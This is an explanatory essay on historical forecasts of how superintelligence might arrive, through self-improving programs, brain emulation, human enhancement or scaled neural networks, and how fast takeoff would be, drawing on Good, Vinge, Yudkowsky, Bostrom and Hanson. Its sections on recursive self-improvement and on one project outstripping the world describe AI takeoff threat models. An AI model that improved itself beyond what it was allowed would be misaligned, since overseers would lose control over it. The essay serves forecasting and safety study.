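# Expected routes to superintelligence and expected takeoff speeds: how the links held

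## Routes to superintelligence, speeds of takeoff, and why writers linked them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. His definition leaves open what form it takes, so a computer program, a simulated brain, an altered human being or even an organisation might qualify. Since the 1960s, writers on the subject have tended to link two questions. The first is which technology will get there first, known here as the route. The second is how long takeoff will last, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

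Writers usually expected a program that rewrites itself to take off fast, perhaps within days, and simulated brains or enhanced humans to bring slower change in which more people had a share. AI then advanced through the training of ever larger neural networks, a method few of these writers had in mind. Whether to drop their expectations about speed along with those about the route depends on why they linked the two.

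### The routes

A self-improving program, or seed AI, is software that understands its own design well enough to improve it. Bostrom describes early versions that improve through trial and error and with their programmers' help, and later versions that design their own new algorithms. Each improved version is then better at designing the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

Whole brain emulation copies a mind instead of designing one. Technicians would preserve a particular brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them with electron microscopes, reconstruct the network of neurons by automated image analysis, and run the resulting model on a powerful computer. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a world of emulated people, calls such a person an "em". The method requires a good account of how the brain's small parts behave, which is still very demanding, but it requires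 no theory of how thought works. When Bostrom wrote, nobody had emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists had known since the mid-1980s.

Human enhancement would raise the intelligence of biological people through drugs, implants or genetics. Bostrom thought embryo selection was the most promising method. He estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred at most 18.8. Repeating the one-in-ten choice for five generations might add as many as 65.

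Another route is scaling, which means improving neural networks mainly by training them with more data and more computation, or compute. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, which a training process sets using data. Bostrom's list of paths has no separate entry for scaling. It mentions neural networks as one example of a brain-inspired technique, within the broad category of artificial intelligence that also contains the seed AI. At least at the start, a seed AI improves itself, whereas engineers improve a neural network by paying for a larger training run.

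### Four meanings of speed

Barnett (2020) collected about a dozen senses of "takeoff" in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed. Most of the disagreement is about four questions: how long the transition takes, whether it has jumps, whether one project gets ahead, and how soon the economy changes.

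Bostrom measures a takeoff from the point when a machine reaches rough parity with a representative adult of 2014 who has the usual information sources and tools of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined ability of humanity. A takeoff is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories reflect what people could do in the time. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one policy after another. Over months, they could apply existing institutions to the problem but could hardly build new ones. If the takeoff lasted only a few hours, everything would depend on preparations already in place.

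The bands measure time from parity, so they don't indicate how far away parity is. Someone could expect human-level AI to take a century and superintelligence to follow within hours. The bands also need a recognisable starting point. Barnett reports an objection from Tobias Baumann, who expects AI to surpass people in some domains and not in others, so there may be no particular day on which to start counting. Eleizer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a very fast takeoff, yet the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his range at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point, which spans two of Bostrom's bands.

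Whether progress jumps is a separate question from how fast it is. Barnett takes his definition of a jump from Katja Grace, who counts an advance as discontinuous when it lifts some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect by extrapolating from the past. The size of the jump is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Continuous progress has no such jumps, but it can be extremely fast. A quantity that steadily doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years, so it grows 512-fold without leaving its trend. Suppose another quantity grows by 10% a year and one day jumps tenfold. On Grace's measure the jump is worth about 24 years of progress, since 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10, but the quantity grows only about thirteenfold over the same three years, including the jump.

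Smooth progress can also feel like a jump to people living through it. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of growth is the same. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the smoother path may even be the shorter one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, while in a world of sudden breakthroughs nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. The post presents this only as a weak expectation, but it is reason enough not to use "slow" to mean "continuous".

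Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether a single project would outstrip the rest of the world, which is called a local takeoff. In a multipolar outcome, many competing parties hold advanced systems and none dominates. Hanson doubted that progress would be so uneven between projects, so readers have often labeled his view "slow". Barnett calls this label inaccurate. Hanson argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, compared with about 25 years for world output now.

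Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by how soon the economy changes. In his "slow" takeoff, world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. But economic change can lag well behind AI's abilities. According to one reply to the post on "slow" takeoff, a short takeoff driven by software alone would produce very superhuman AI before global growth reached anything like 25% a year. Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, compares Bostrom's bands with Christiano's test and remarks that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. The same ambiguity appears in an introductory textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which associates slow takeoff both with time to adapt and with economic growth of 10 to 30% a year. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, which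 gives institutions little time to adapt.

### Why a route would set a pace

Any technology needs several inputs, and the scarcest one limits how fast it develops. A route to superintelligence determines which inputs are needed and therefore largely determines which will run short. This is the general reason for expecting route and speed to be linked, though the link works differently for each input.

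Researchers may work for decades with little to show until somebody has the right idea, but using it then takes little further effort because software can be copied in seconds. Bostrom thought that attempts at general AI might fail almost completely until the last critical component was in place. He also found it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon hit on the insight needed to write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer. A forecaster who believes that insight is the scarce input therefore has reason to expect a sudden advance, a short transition and a small team ahead of everyone else. Writers probably came to treat the different senses of speed as one largely because they coincide in this case.

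Bostrom supposed that the first human brain emulation might require an industrial park with hundreds of scanners, which would be hard to assemble quickly or in secret. Once researchers could emulate small pieces of brain tissue automatically, he expected them to move on to larger and larger brains, from roundworm to honeybee, mouse, monkey and human. After the first step, the stages would differ mostly in the size of the brain. This kind of progress would give others warning and give competitors a chance to buy the same equipment.

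Human generations are the hardest input to speed up. Each takes twenty to thirty years, so five rounds of embryo selection would run well into the twenty-second century. Better genetic techniques could shorten the selection, but the children would still have to grow up, and Bostrom thought this delay weighed strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff. He reasoned similarly about improved organisations, whose members work at human speed however well they are managed.

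How suddenly a breakthrough comes depends more on which input matures last than on the route, as Bostrom's treatment of emulation shows. If scanning or computing power matures last, people will see a succession of animal emulations first and can guess that human ones will follow. But if scans are plentiful and computers are fast while the models of individual neurons still contain errors that nobody can find, the system will do nothing useful until someone removes the last error. It may then abruptly start working as a mind. Just before that happens, even specialists might be unable to tell how many errors remain.

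The scarce input can also change at human parity, just as takeoff begins, which many short statements of the link leave out. Building the first human brain emulation requires scanners and image analysis. Improving it afterwards mostly means changing software, for instance by adding neurons to some region of the cortex and observing the effect, and its owners can make as many copies as their hardware allows. Bostrom therefore expected further gains to become easier once the first human emulation existed, and to become harder again only when the easy improvements had run out. A long approach to human level, with plenty of warning, could thus be followed by rapid progress beyond it.

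| Route | Scarce input | Speed that writers usually expected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving program | Insight | Fast in Bostrom's sense, sudden, one project far ahead |
| Brain emulation | Scanning, hardware or neuron models, whichever matures last | A visible approach, then growth across a shared economy |
| Human enhancement | Human generations | Slow in Bostrom's sense |
| Scaled neural networks | Compute, data and the money to pay for them | Few early forecasts; gradual if supply grows gradually |

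Several authors do not fit the table. Hanson's emulation economy is shared but doubles in months. Bostrom allowed for an abrupt arrival by emulation and thought slow takeoffs improbable in general. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* comes close to reversing the pairing. It dismisses as absurd the idea that AI research could go from clearly subhuman to clearly superhuman results in hours or days, but concedes that emulating human-level minds at much more than natural speed might change this somewhat. Muehlhauser (2012) set no time limit on an "intelligence explosion", requiring only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Eric Drexler, in Barnett's summary, accepted that AI research would feed back into itself but denied that a single system need do the improving. He saw self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working on a system to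 a system working alone on itself.

### Scoring a forecast that begins with "if"

Most of these forecasts are conditional, and people often judge them wrongly. For example, "If emulation comes first, takeoff will be gradual" is not a prediction about which technology will come first. If emulation doesn't come first, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

A hypothetical writer in 2010 gives a 70% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level machine intelligence, and a 90% chance that takeoff will be gradual if it is. Neural networks then get there first. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so the 70% forecast scores 0.7², or 0.49, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.09 if emulation had come first. The 90% forecast can't be scored, because it applied only if emulation came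 first, so neither a gradual nor a sudden takeoff with neural networks would count for or against it. The two forecasts also don't show what the writer expected of neural networks. Emulation followed by a gradual takeoff accounts for 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of the writer's probability. The writer has not divided the 30% left for all other routes between gradual and sudden takeoffs, so the overall chance of a gradual takeoff could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

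The route, the link and the mechanism can therefore be judged separately. The route is wrong if the technology the forecaster favoured does not come first. The link is wrong if that technology does come first but takeoff differs from their prediction, though one failure of a forecast made with 90% confidence is strong evidence against it, not proof. The mechanism is the reason they gave for the link, and it can sometimes be tested on a route they never considered.

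The Astral Codex Ten essay judges Hanson's position probably less relevant than it was in 2008, because he thought AI would begin with uploaded brains and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. That is a fair criticism of the route he expected, but it doesn't address his reasons for doubting that one project would leave the world behind. The same essay describes Christiano as reviving some of Hanson's old arguments in 2018, after the favoured technology had changed.

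Mechanisms should be judged strictly, because almost any failed prediction can look sound if it is restated loosely enough. The forecaster should have stated the mechanism at the time. It should imply something observable on the new route, in the same sense of speed that the forecaster used, and the conditions it relies on should hold there. Bostrom's point about children needing time to grow up fails the last requirement, because neural networks have no childhood of that kind. His point about a missing insight passes, because one can check whether neural networks did little for years and then improved suddenly when somebody found the final piece. Hanson's expectation that no single project would far outrun the others can also be checked, by measuring how long leading developers keep their lead. Bostrom measures takeoff speed from human parity, so a smooth climb below that level does not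 settle how fast the climb will be above it.

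## 1965–2007: self-improving programs, hardware trends and the first expectations of speed

The idea behind most forecasts of a fast takeoff is older than the term "seed AI". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Over the next half-century, other writers developed this idea into forecasts of takeoffs lasting anywhere from a day or two to a couple of decades. Most agreed that machines would come to improve machines, but they disagreed about how long each improvement would take.

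### Good's argument, premise by premise

The version that later writers quote is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
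4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third line follows from the first two. As the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010), if people built the first such machine, it can improve on itself because it is a better designer than any person. The fourth line needs further premises, which Chalmers supplies. The machines must use their abilities, which a war, a ban or disinclination could prevent. Gains in intelligence must also keep bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

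The thesis could fail even if every machine built a better one. Suppose, using Chalmers's figures, that a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving, but their intelligence would never be more than about 21% above the starting point (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... ≈ 1.21).

Even if the thesis holds and each machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't establish whether doing so takes an afternoon or thirty years. Chalmers points out that his own step-by-step version omits the words "soon after", and he restores them by adding the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He cautiously defines "soon" as "within decades", although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last step and notes that some people would say days.

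In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that medicine and other pressing fields would make "giant strides every month", and defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. This definition sets no deadline. In a note at the end of the essay, the editor objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make any progress on them.

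Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", rather than to be a hand-written program that edits itself, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use. In the 1962 essay he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and slightly more to reach that of a baby Newton. People would teach the machine its own construction and ask it for a better design only after that. The early part of this plan looks more like scaling than like seed AI, since the engineers get more intelligence by paying for a larger machine. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good hoped that specially bred men and women would bring about an "explosive" development. He thus used the same word for human enhancement, which later writers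 treated as the slow route.

### What the time per redesign does

Suppose each redesign doubles a machine's ability and the first takes a year. Every later redesign could also take a year, or each could take half as long as the one before, because a machine twice as able does the work in half the time.

| Redesigns completed | Ability (start = 1) | Time if each takes a year | Time if each takes half as long as the last |
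|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 18 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 17 hours short of 2 years |
| 20 | About 1 million | 20 years | 1 minute short of 2 years |

If each redesign takes the same time, ability after *t* years is 2ᵗ. This is ordinary exponential growth, which eventually reaches any level but stays finite at every date. If each redesign takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never passes two years however many terms one adds. Ability after *t* years is then 2 ÷ (2 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 2.

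Redesigns that keep getting quicker reach a limit only if their times shrink fast enough for the sum to stay bounded. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the limit comes after ten years. If they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the sum grows without bound, so ability grows faster than exponentially but is still finite on every date.

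In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, he argued, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, so the whole series takes four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and separates it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

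No real process can fit twenty redesigns into its last moments, because physics limits speed and energy. A minimum redesign time removes the infinity but does not necessarily make takeoff slow. If every redesign takes at least a week, growth settles at one doubling a week, and ability still rises a millionfold in twenty weeks. How short the intervals become matters more than whether the curve reaches infinity, and that is an engineering question that Good's premises don't address.

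### Vinge: four routes and one expectation of speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect. Vinge based his estimate of the date on the steady trend in computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

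Vinge's argument about speed applies to all four. People can solve problems thousands of times faster than evolution because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. He expected minds that run such simulations faster still to bring a change of similar size, and to create even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought the runaway would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution and might surprise the researchers who set it off. He asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards, and answered that the human era would be over. He admitted that he had only analogies to offer here, chiefly the rise of humankind, so the days and months are an illustration rather than a calculated forecast.

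Vinge considered amplified human intelligence "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He also thought people were already amplifying intelligence without calling it that. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he thought the Internet might bring on the singularity first. He expected progress by this route to be gradual and mostly unnoticed, but he gave no slower timetable for what would follow. Bostrom later argued that biology would hold enhancement back.

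Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer, but he gave up this hope by the end of his essay. He also did not count on the benefits being shared. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

### Seed AI

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) narrowed the argument to seed AI and explained what such a program would rewrite in itself and why this mattered.

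At first the program would only tune small parts of itself against simple performance measures that its programmers supplied, much as an optimising compiler speeds up code without changing what the code does. Later it would understand what a piece of code was for and could replace one algorithm with another that served the same purpose. In the most advanced stage that Yudkowsky describes, it could relate the idea of intelligence to its own thought processes, and those processes to its source code, and could then invent a new process and implement it.

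Access to the code mattered because people have nothing like it. We can think about our thoughts but not about our individual neurons, and we can't edit those neurons. Yudkowsky called human culture a weakly self-improving process because knowledge makes it easier to get more knowledge, but our brains stay the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because each improvement could also make it better at improving itself. He also thought that programmers could give the AI a sense for code, comparable to eyesight. He compared human programmers, who lack this sense, to blind painters, and thought that an AI with it might beat them at programming before it matched them at anything else.

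Yudkowsky based his expectation of speed on hardware as much as on the self-improvement loop. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could carry out billions of sequential steps in the same time. An AI that showed an important result might also attract the money for hundreds of times as much computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that prefrontal brain capacity grew sixfold between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, over five million years. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows that much in 3.9 years.

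Treating thinking speed as the only constraint leads to forecasts of hours or weeks. A year of design work takes about a week for a mind fifty times faster than a human one, and about nine hours for a mind a thousand times faster. But this holds only for work that consists of thinking. If a redesign also requires a new chip factory, or an experiment that occupies the hardware for three months, the fast mind spends most of its time waiting. Researchers addressed this problem in the 2020s in models of automated AI research. Vinge had already questioned whether speed alone was enough, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

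Yudkowsky's paper is cautious about the early stages of self-improvement. He wrote that nobody could count on exponential growth from an unintelligent core, that human programmers would dominate development at first, and that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He saw intelligence as a large system of specialised parts with no single essence to discover, and he dismissed neural networks as tools that are useful on their own but don't add up to a mind. He therefore expected the seed to take long and difficult work rather than one flash of insight, followed by a process with no exponential ceiling on its speed. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether that process would be very quick.

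### Forecasts paced by hardware

Other writers who expected human-level AI based their forecasts on the falling price of computation. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) estimated when computers would match the raw power of the brain. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computers would reach this level in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which might leave computers short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

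If hardware improves steadily, even this enormous disagreement affects only the date of parity, not the pace afterward. With a doubling every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about 15 years and a factor of ten billion about 50. If ability keeps pace with hardware, a project that can afford one brain's worth of computing power can afford a thousand brains' worth 15 years later. A takeoff of that length falls between Bostrom's moderate and slow bands.

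The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by about 2030. Chalmers notes that this date rested on an estimate of when people could emulate a whole brain. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity at 2045, about fifteen years later. Chalmers repeats Yudkowsky's classification, which puts Kurzweil in a school of "accelerating change" and Good in a separate school of "intelligence explosion". Kurzweil expected progress to speed up along the curve that technology was already on. People who were sure that AI was coming therefore never all agreed that it would mean a takeoff within days.

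Chalmers objected that software was the bigger bottleneck, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware curves were a poor guide to the date. They are also an uncertain guide to the pace, because human engineers produced the steady hardware trend, and it might not stay steady once machines do some of the engineering.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had put this feedback into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, with both set to 1 at the start. Spending at a rate *R* adds machine researchers, so d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. Researchers make computing cheaper, so d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, where *A* is about 0.173. If *c* stayed at 1, the cost of computing would keep halving every four years. If *c*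 grows, both quantities reach infinity on a definite date. That date is about four and a half years away with *R* = 1, where a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. It is 11 years away with *R* = 0.1 and about 21 and a half with *R* = 0.01.

Solomonoff thought 0.1 a reasonable figure, and with it most of the growth comes at the end. In his equations, the community doubles in a little over five years, grows tenfold in almost ten, and reaches a hundred times its original size only one year later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and settled for a factor of at least 100. He also allowed about ten years before this growth to get from the first machine with roughly human problem-solving ability to ten thousand copies of it. That makes about two decades from parity to a research community a hundred times the size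 of the human one, which is slow in Bostrom's sense even though the machines are improving the technology they run on. Insight is a factor in his forecast only before parity, where he called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and guessed that it might take anywhere from one year to fifty.

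## 1994–2016: brain emulation and the expected takeoff of a shared economy

Solomonoff's forecast depended on somebody finding a general theory of problem solving. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if nobody found one but engineers learned to copy human brains into computers. He argued that copying alone would transform the economy, because factories could produce trained workers. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research, and his impression was that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face.

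Hanson developed this scenario for more than twenty years, up to his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected advantage to spread gradually among firms, but he did not expect growth itself to be gradual, though readers have often called his forecast slow.

### Porting a mind and copying a worker

The scenario begins when computers have roughly the brain's processing power but nobody can program them to think. Neuroscientists then learn how each synapse, cell or cluster of cells responds to signals from its neighbours. With that knowledge and a scan of somebody's brain, a computer can run a copy of it. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which requires the programmer to understand the programming language but not how the program works.

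Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, thought it was a mistake to compare emulating a brain to emulating a computer. Lee argued that one computer can emulate another because a human designer specified which details matter. Hanson quotes this argument in his reply, *Signal Mappers Decouple*. Nobody wrote such a specification for the brain, and Lee expected small errors in the models of nerve cells to grow into large ones, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

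Lee's comparison with the weather sets a higher standard than the scenario requires. A weather model can produce realistic weather even if it can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next month. Similarly, an em can do its original's job even if it says something the original would not have said, and in 1994 Hanson asked only for the same general behaviour. He did expect most early attempts to fail, for instance because the model got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong and the em went mad. How much error a working mind can tolerate is an empirical question that nobody has come close to answering for a human brain.

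Once an em can do paid work, copying drives down wages. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer. Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year and the computer needed to run one costs $20,000 a year. The lawyer agrees to be copied, and the copy borrows the money for her own hardware, repays it from her fees and still considers her life worth living. The same deal remains attractive at $100,000 and at $50,000, so the copying continues and pay falls until it nears the lowest income that some capable em will accept. A few willing ems are enough, since each can supply any number of copies. Human lawyers and less willing ems then lose their jobs, although there are more contract lawyers than ever.

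Hanson allowed for some delays. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, so each trade can absorb newcomers only at a limited rate. Early ems would lack good bodies, which would protect janitors' jobs for longer than programmers'. A family of copies might also charge well above its hardware costs for a while to recover its training costs, as software companies do.

Total wealth would grow while wages fell, so ordinary people's fortunes would depend on what they owned. Those with shares in companies that lend to ems could stop working and keep getting richer. Those who had only their wages would lose out unless governments taxed ems and shared the proceeds with these people. Hanson thought such a tax much better than a ban. He advised readers to diversify their assets.

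For *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that ems are cheap to make and then applied standard economics and other sciences to one area of life after another. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation, an important assumption because pay falls to the cost of hardware only if nobody restricts copying. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson gave the scenario at least a one percent chance of happening. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, notes that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), granted Hanson the technology but complained that the reasoning about its consequences "simply isn't very rigorous".

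### Doubling times

Hanson had two separate reasons to expect very fast growth, a pattern in economic history and a mechanism, but they don't support the same growth rate.

The pattern comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000). He took estimates of world output over the last two million years and asked whether a few modes, or periods of steady exponential growth, could describe them, with each mode much faster than the last. He joined an old mode with output *x* to a new one with output *y* using the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). The transition to the faster mode is abrupt if *a* is large and very gradual if *a* is close to zero. His best fit has three economic modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier reference point.

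| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140-fold | 2.3 weeks |

To get the last column, Hanson divided the industrial doubling time by each past speed-up. For example, 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by 140 gives about 2.3 weeks. As an illustration, he supposed that a new mode with this doubling time first had a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million B.C. and 2040.

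Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on his choice of formula. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which splits the industrial era into a mode that doubles every 58 years and a later one that doubles every 15. This fit has the same number of adjustable parameters as the other and nearly the same average error (1.8%, compared with 1.7%). But two of its speed-ups are only about fifteenfold and fourfold, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. The forecasts from the two fits therefore differ by a factor of up to about ninety.

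His own statements varied too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the May 2000 revision, he gave a doubling time measured in weeks, but in the December version, Hanson (2000), he wrote that the data "weakly" suggest one measured in days. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within the next century, but in the later paper, as quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that it "could see" one.

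The preferred fit had the industrial mode overtaking the farming mode in 2020, so that part of it can now be checked. At the crossover, the formula sets the growth rate to the average of the two modes' rates, so the economy should be doubling every 12.5 years, or growing by 5.7% a year, and still speeding up. World output takes about 25 years to double. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise concludes that growth over the last half-century has lagged very significantly behind the long-term trends. When Hanson tested the same formula on data up to 1900, it put the crossover at about 2060, which had already suggested that its dates might be unreliable.

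Even with this failure, the forecast doubling time for the next mode is still a matter of weeks. If one starts from a doubling time of 25 years instead of 6.3 and keeps the past speed-ups, the next doubling time is five to nine weeks. The more important assumption is that another speed-up of more than a hundredfold will happen at all. The evidence for it is three earlier cases, one of which concerns the size of animal brains. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the long-run data himself, thought the data so bad that sophisticated mathematics might offer no more insight than informal argument.

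In today's economy, people can build machines quickly, but workers take about two decades to raise and train, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is machinery and *L* is labour, doubling the machinery alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both doubles output. Factories could make the computers that run brain emulations as quickly as they make other machines, so labour and machinery could keep doubling together until land or raw materials ran short.

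This argument is a good reason to expect growth far faster than today's, but not to expect any particular rate. The economy would double about as fast as its factories could build another set of factories and computers. In 2000 Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two, and that formal models of machine labour gave economic doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less". The figure of a few weeks comes from the historical pattern. To reach it, an em economy would need to build chip factories in weeks, when they now take years.

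### A sharp transition that many firms share

In the abstract of his 1994 essay, Hanson predicted "a sharp transition to an upload-dominated world". He thought the change would begin in earnest the day investors realised they could make money by creating ems. He also argued that politicians who delayed uploading would make the transition more sudden, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so ems would be fast and cheap to copy from the start.

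In *Emulations Go Foom*, a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson explained what he expected to be gradual. He expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a one-percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. When one produced a sane and cooperative em, investors would put large sums into its rivals. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

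The first ems might also be too expensive to sell. Teams would repeatedly cut corners in the simulation and check that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected them to make ems several orders of magnitude cheaper fairly easily, mostly through many small improvements, before further gains became hard to find. Regulators, customers and employers might then take months or years to adapt. Different teams might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell ems, and to make them really cheap.

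He thought a leading firm might still make many trillions of dollars, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he expected knowledge to leak between firms, as it had between farming societies and between industrial ones. In his view, humans left chimpanzees so far behind because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations.

Many firms could share an em economy even if almost all its workers were copies of very few people. In the 1994 essay, Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people to be uploaded might fill almost all the jobs. In a post in the same 2008 debate, Carl Shulman, later a researcher on AI forecasting, explained how competition would reinforce this concentration. Even a slightly more productive em could outbid the others for scarce hardware, so small differences in productivity would lead to very large differences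 in market share.

### Which technology is ready last

According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's scenario needs fast, cheap computers and brain scanners, as well as good models of brain cells. Bostrom argued that the order in which these matured would affect how suddenly emulation arrived. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate the probabilities of the possible orders.

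His program generated 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one, it randomly chose how finely a simulation must represent the brain, how quickly computing would get cheaper before levelling off, and a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars. It also chose a starting date for serious research within the next thirty years. Scanning took about a decade from that date, with a wide spread, and the time needed to model brain cells varied much more. Emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and cell models were all ready. In the futures where it arrived at all, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

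| Last to be ready | Share of futures, using 2006 data on computing | Share, using 2001 data | What people would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Emulated small animals well in advance |
| Models of brain cells | 35% | 51% | Possibly a sudden breakthrough in a field that seemed stuck |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | A few scanned brains serving as templates for many ems |

Changing only the data on past computing costs reverses the order of the two most likely cases. Sandberg warned that the model largely restates his own guesses, so the percentages are weak evidence about which technology will be last. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that the model made computing costs reach an absolute floor by about 2040. Sandberg later tried a curve without a floor and reported that his conclusions did not change drastically.

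The model is more useful for showing how many ems would exist at the start. Sandberg estimated that ems begin to compete with people when one costs about a million dollars to run. If computing power arrives last, the first em costs between a million and a billion dollars. At a billion dollars, its cost must fall a thousandfold before it competes with people, which takes about 15 years if costs halve every eighteen months. If cell models or scanning arrive last, computers may already have been fast enough for decades. In the most extreme quarter of those futures, a million dollars would run several billion ems immediately. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such cases, but they show that emulation could add a lot of labour suddenly instead of a little at a time.

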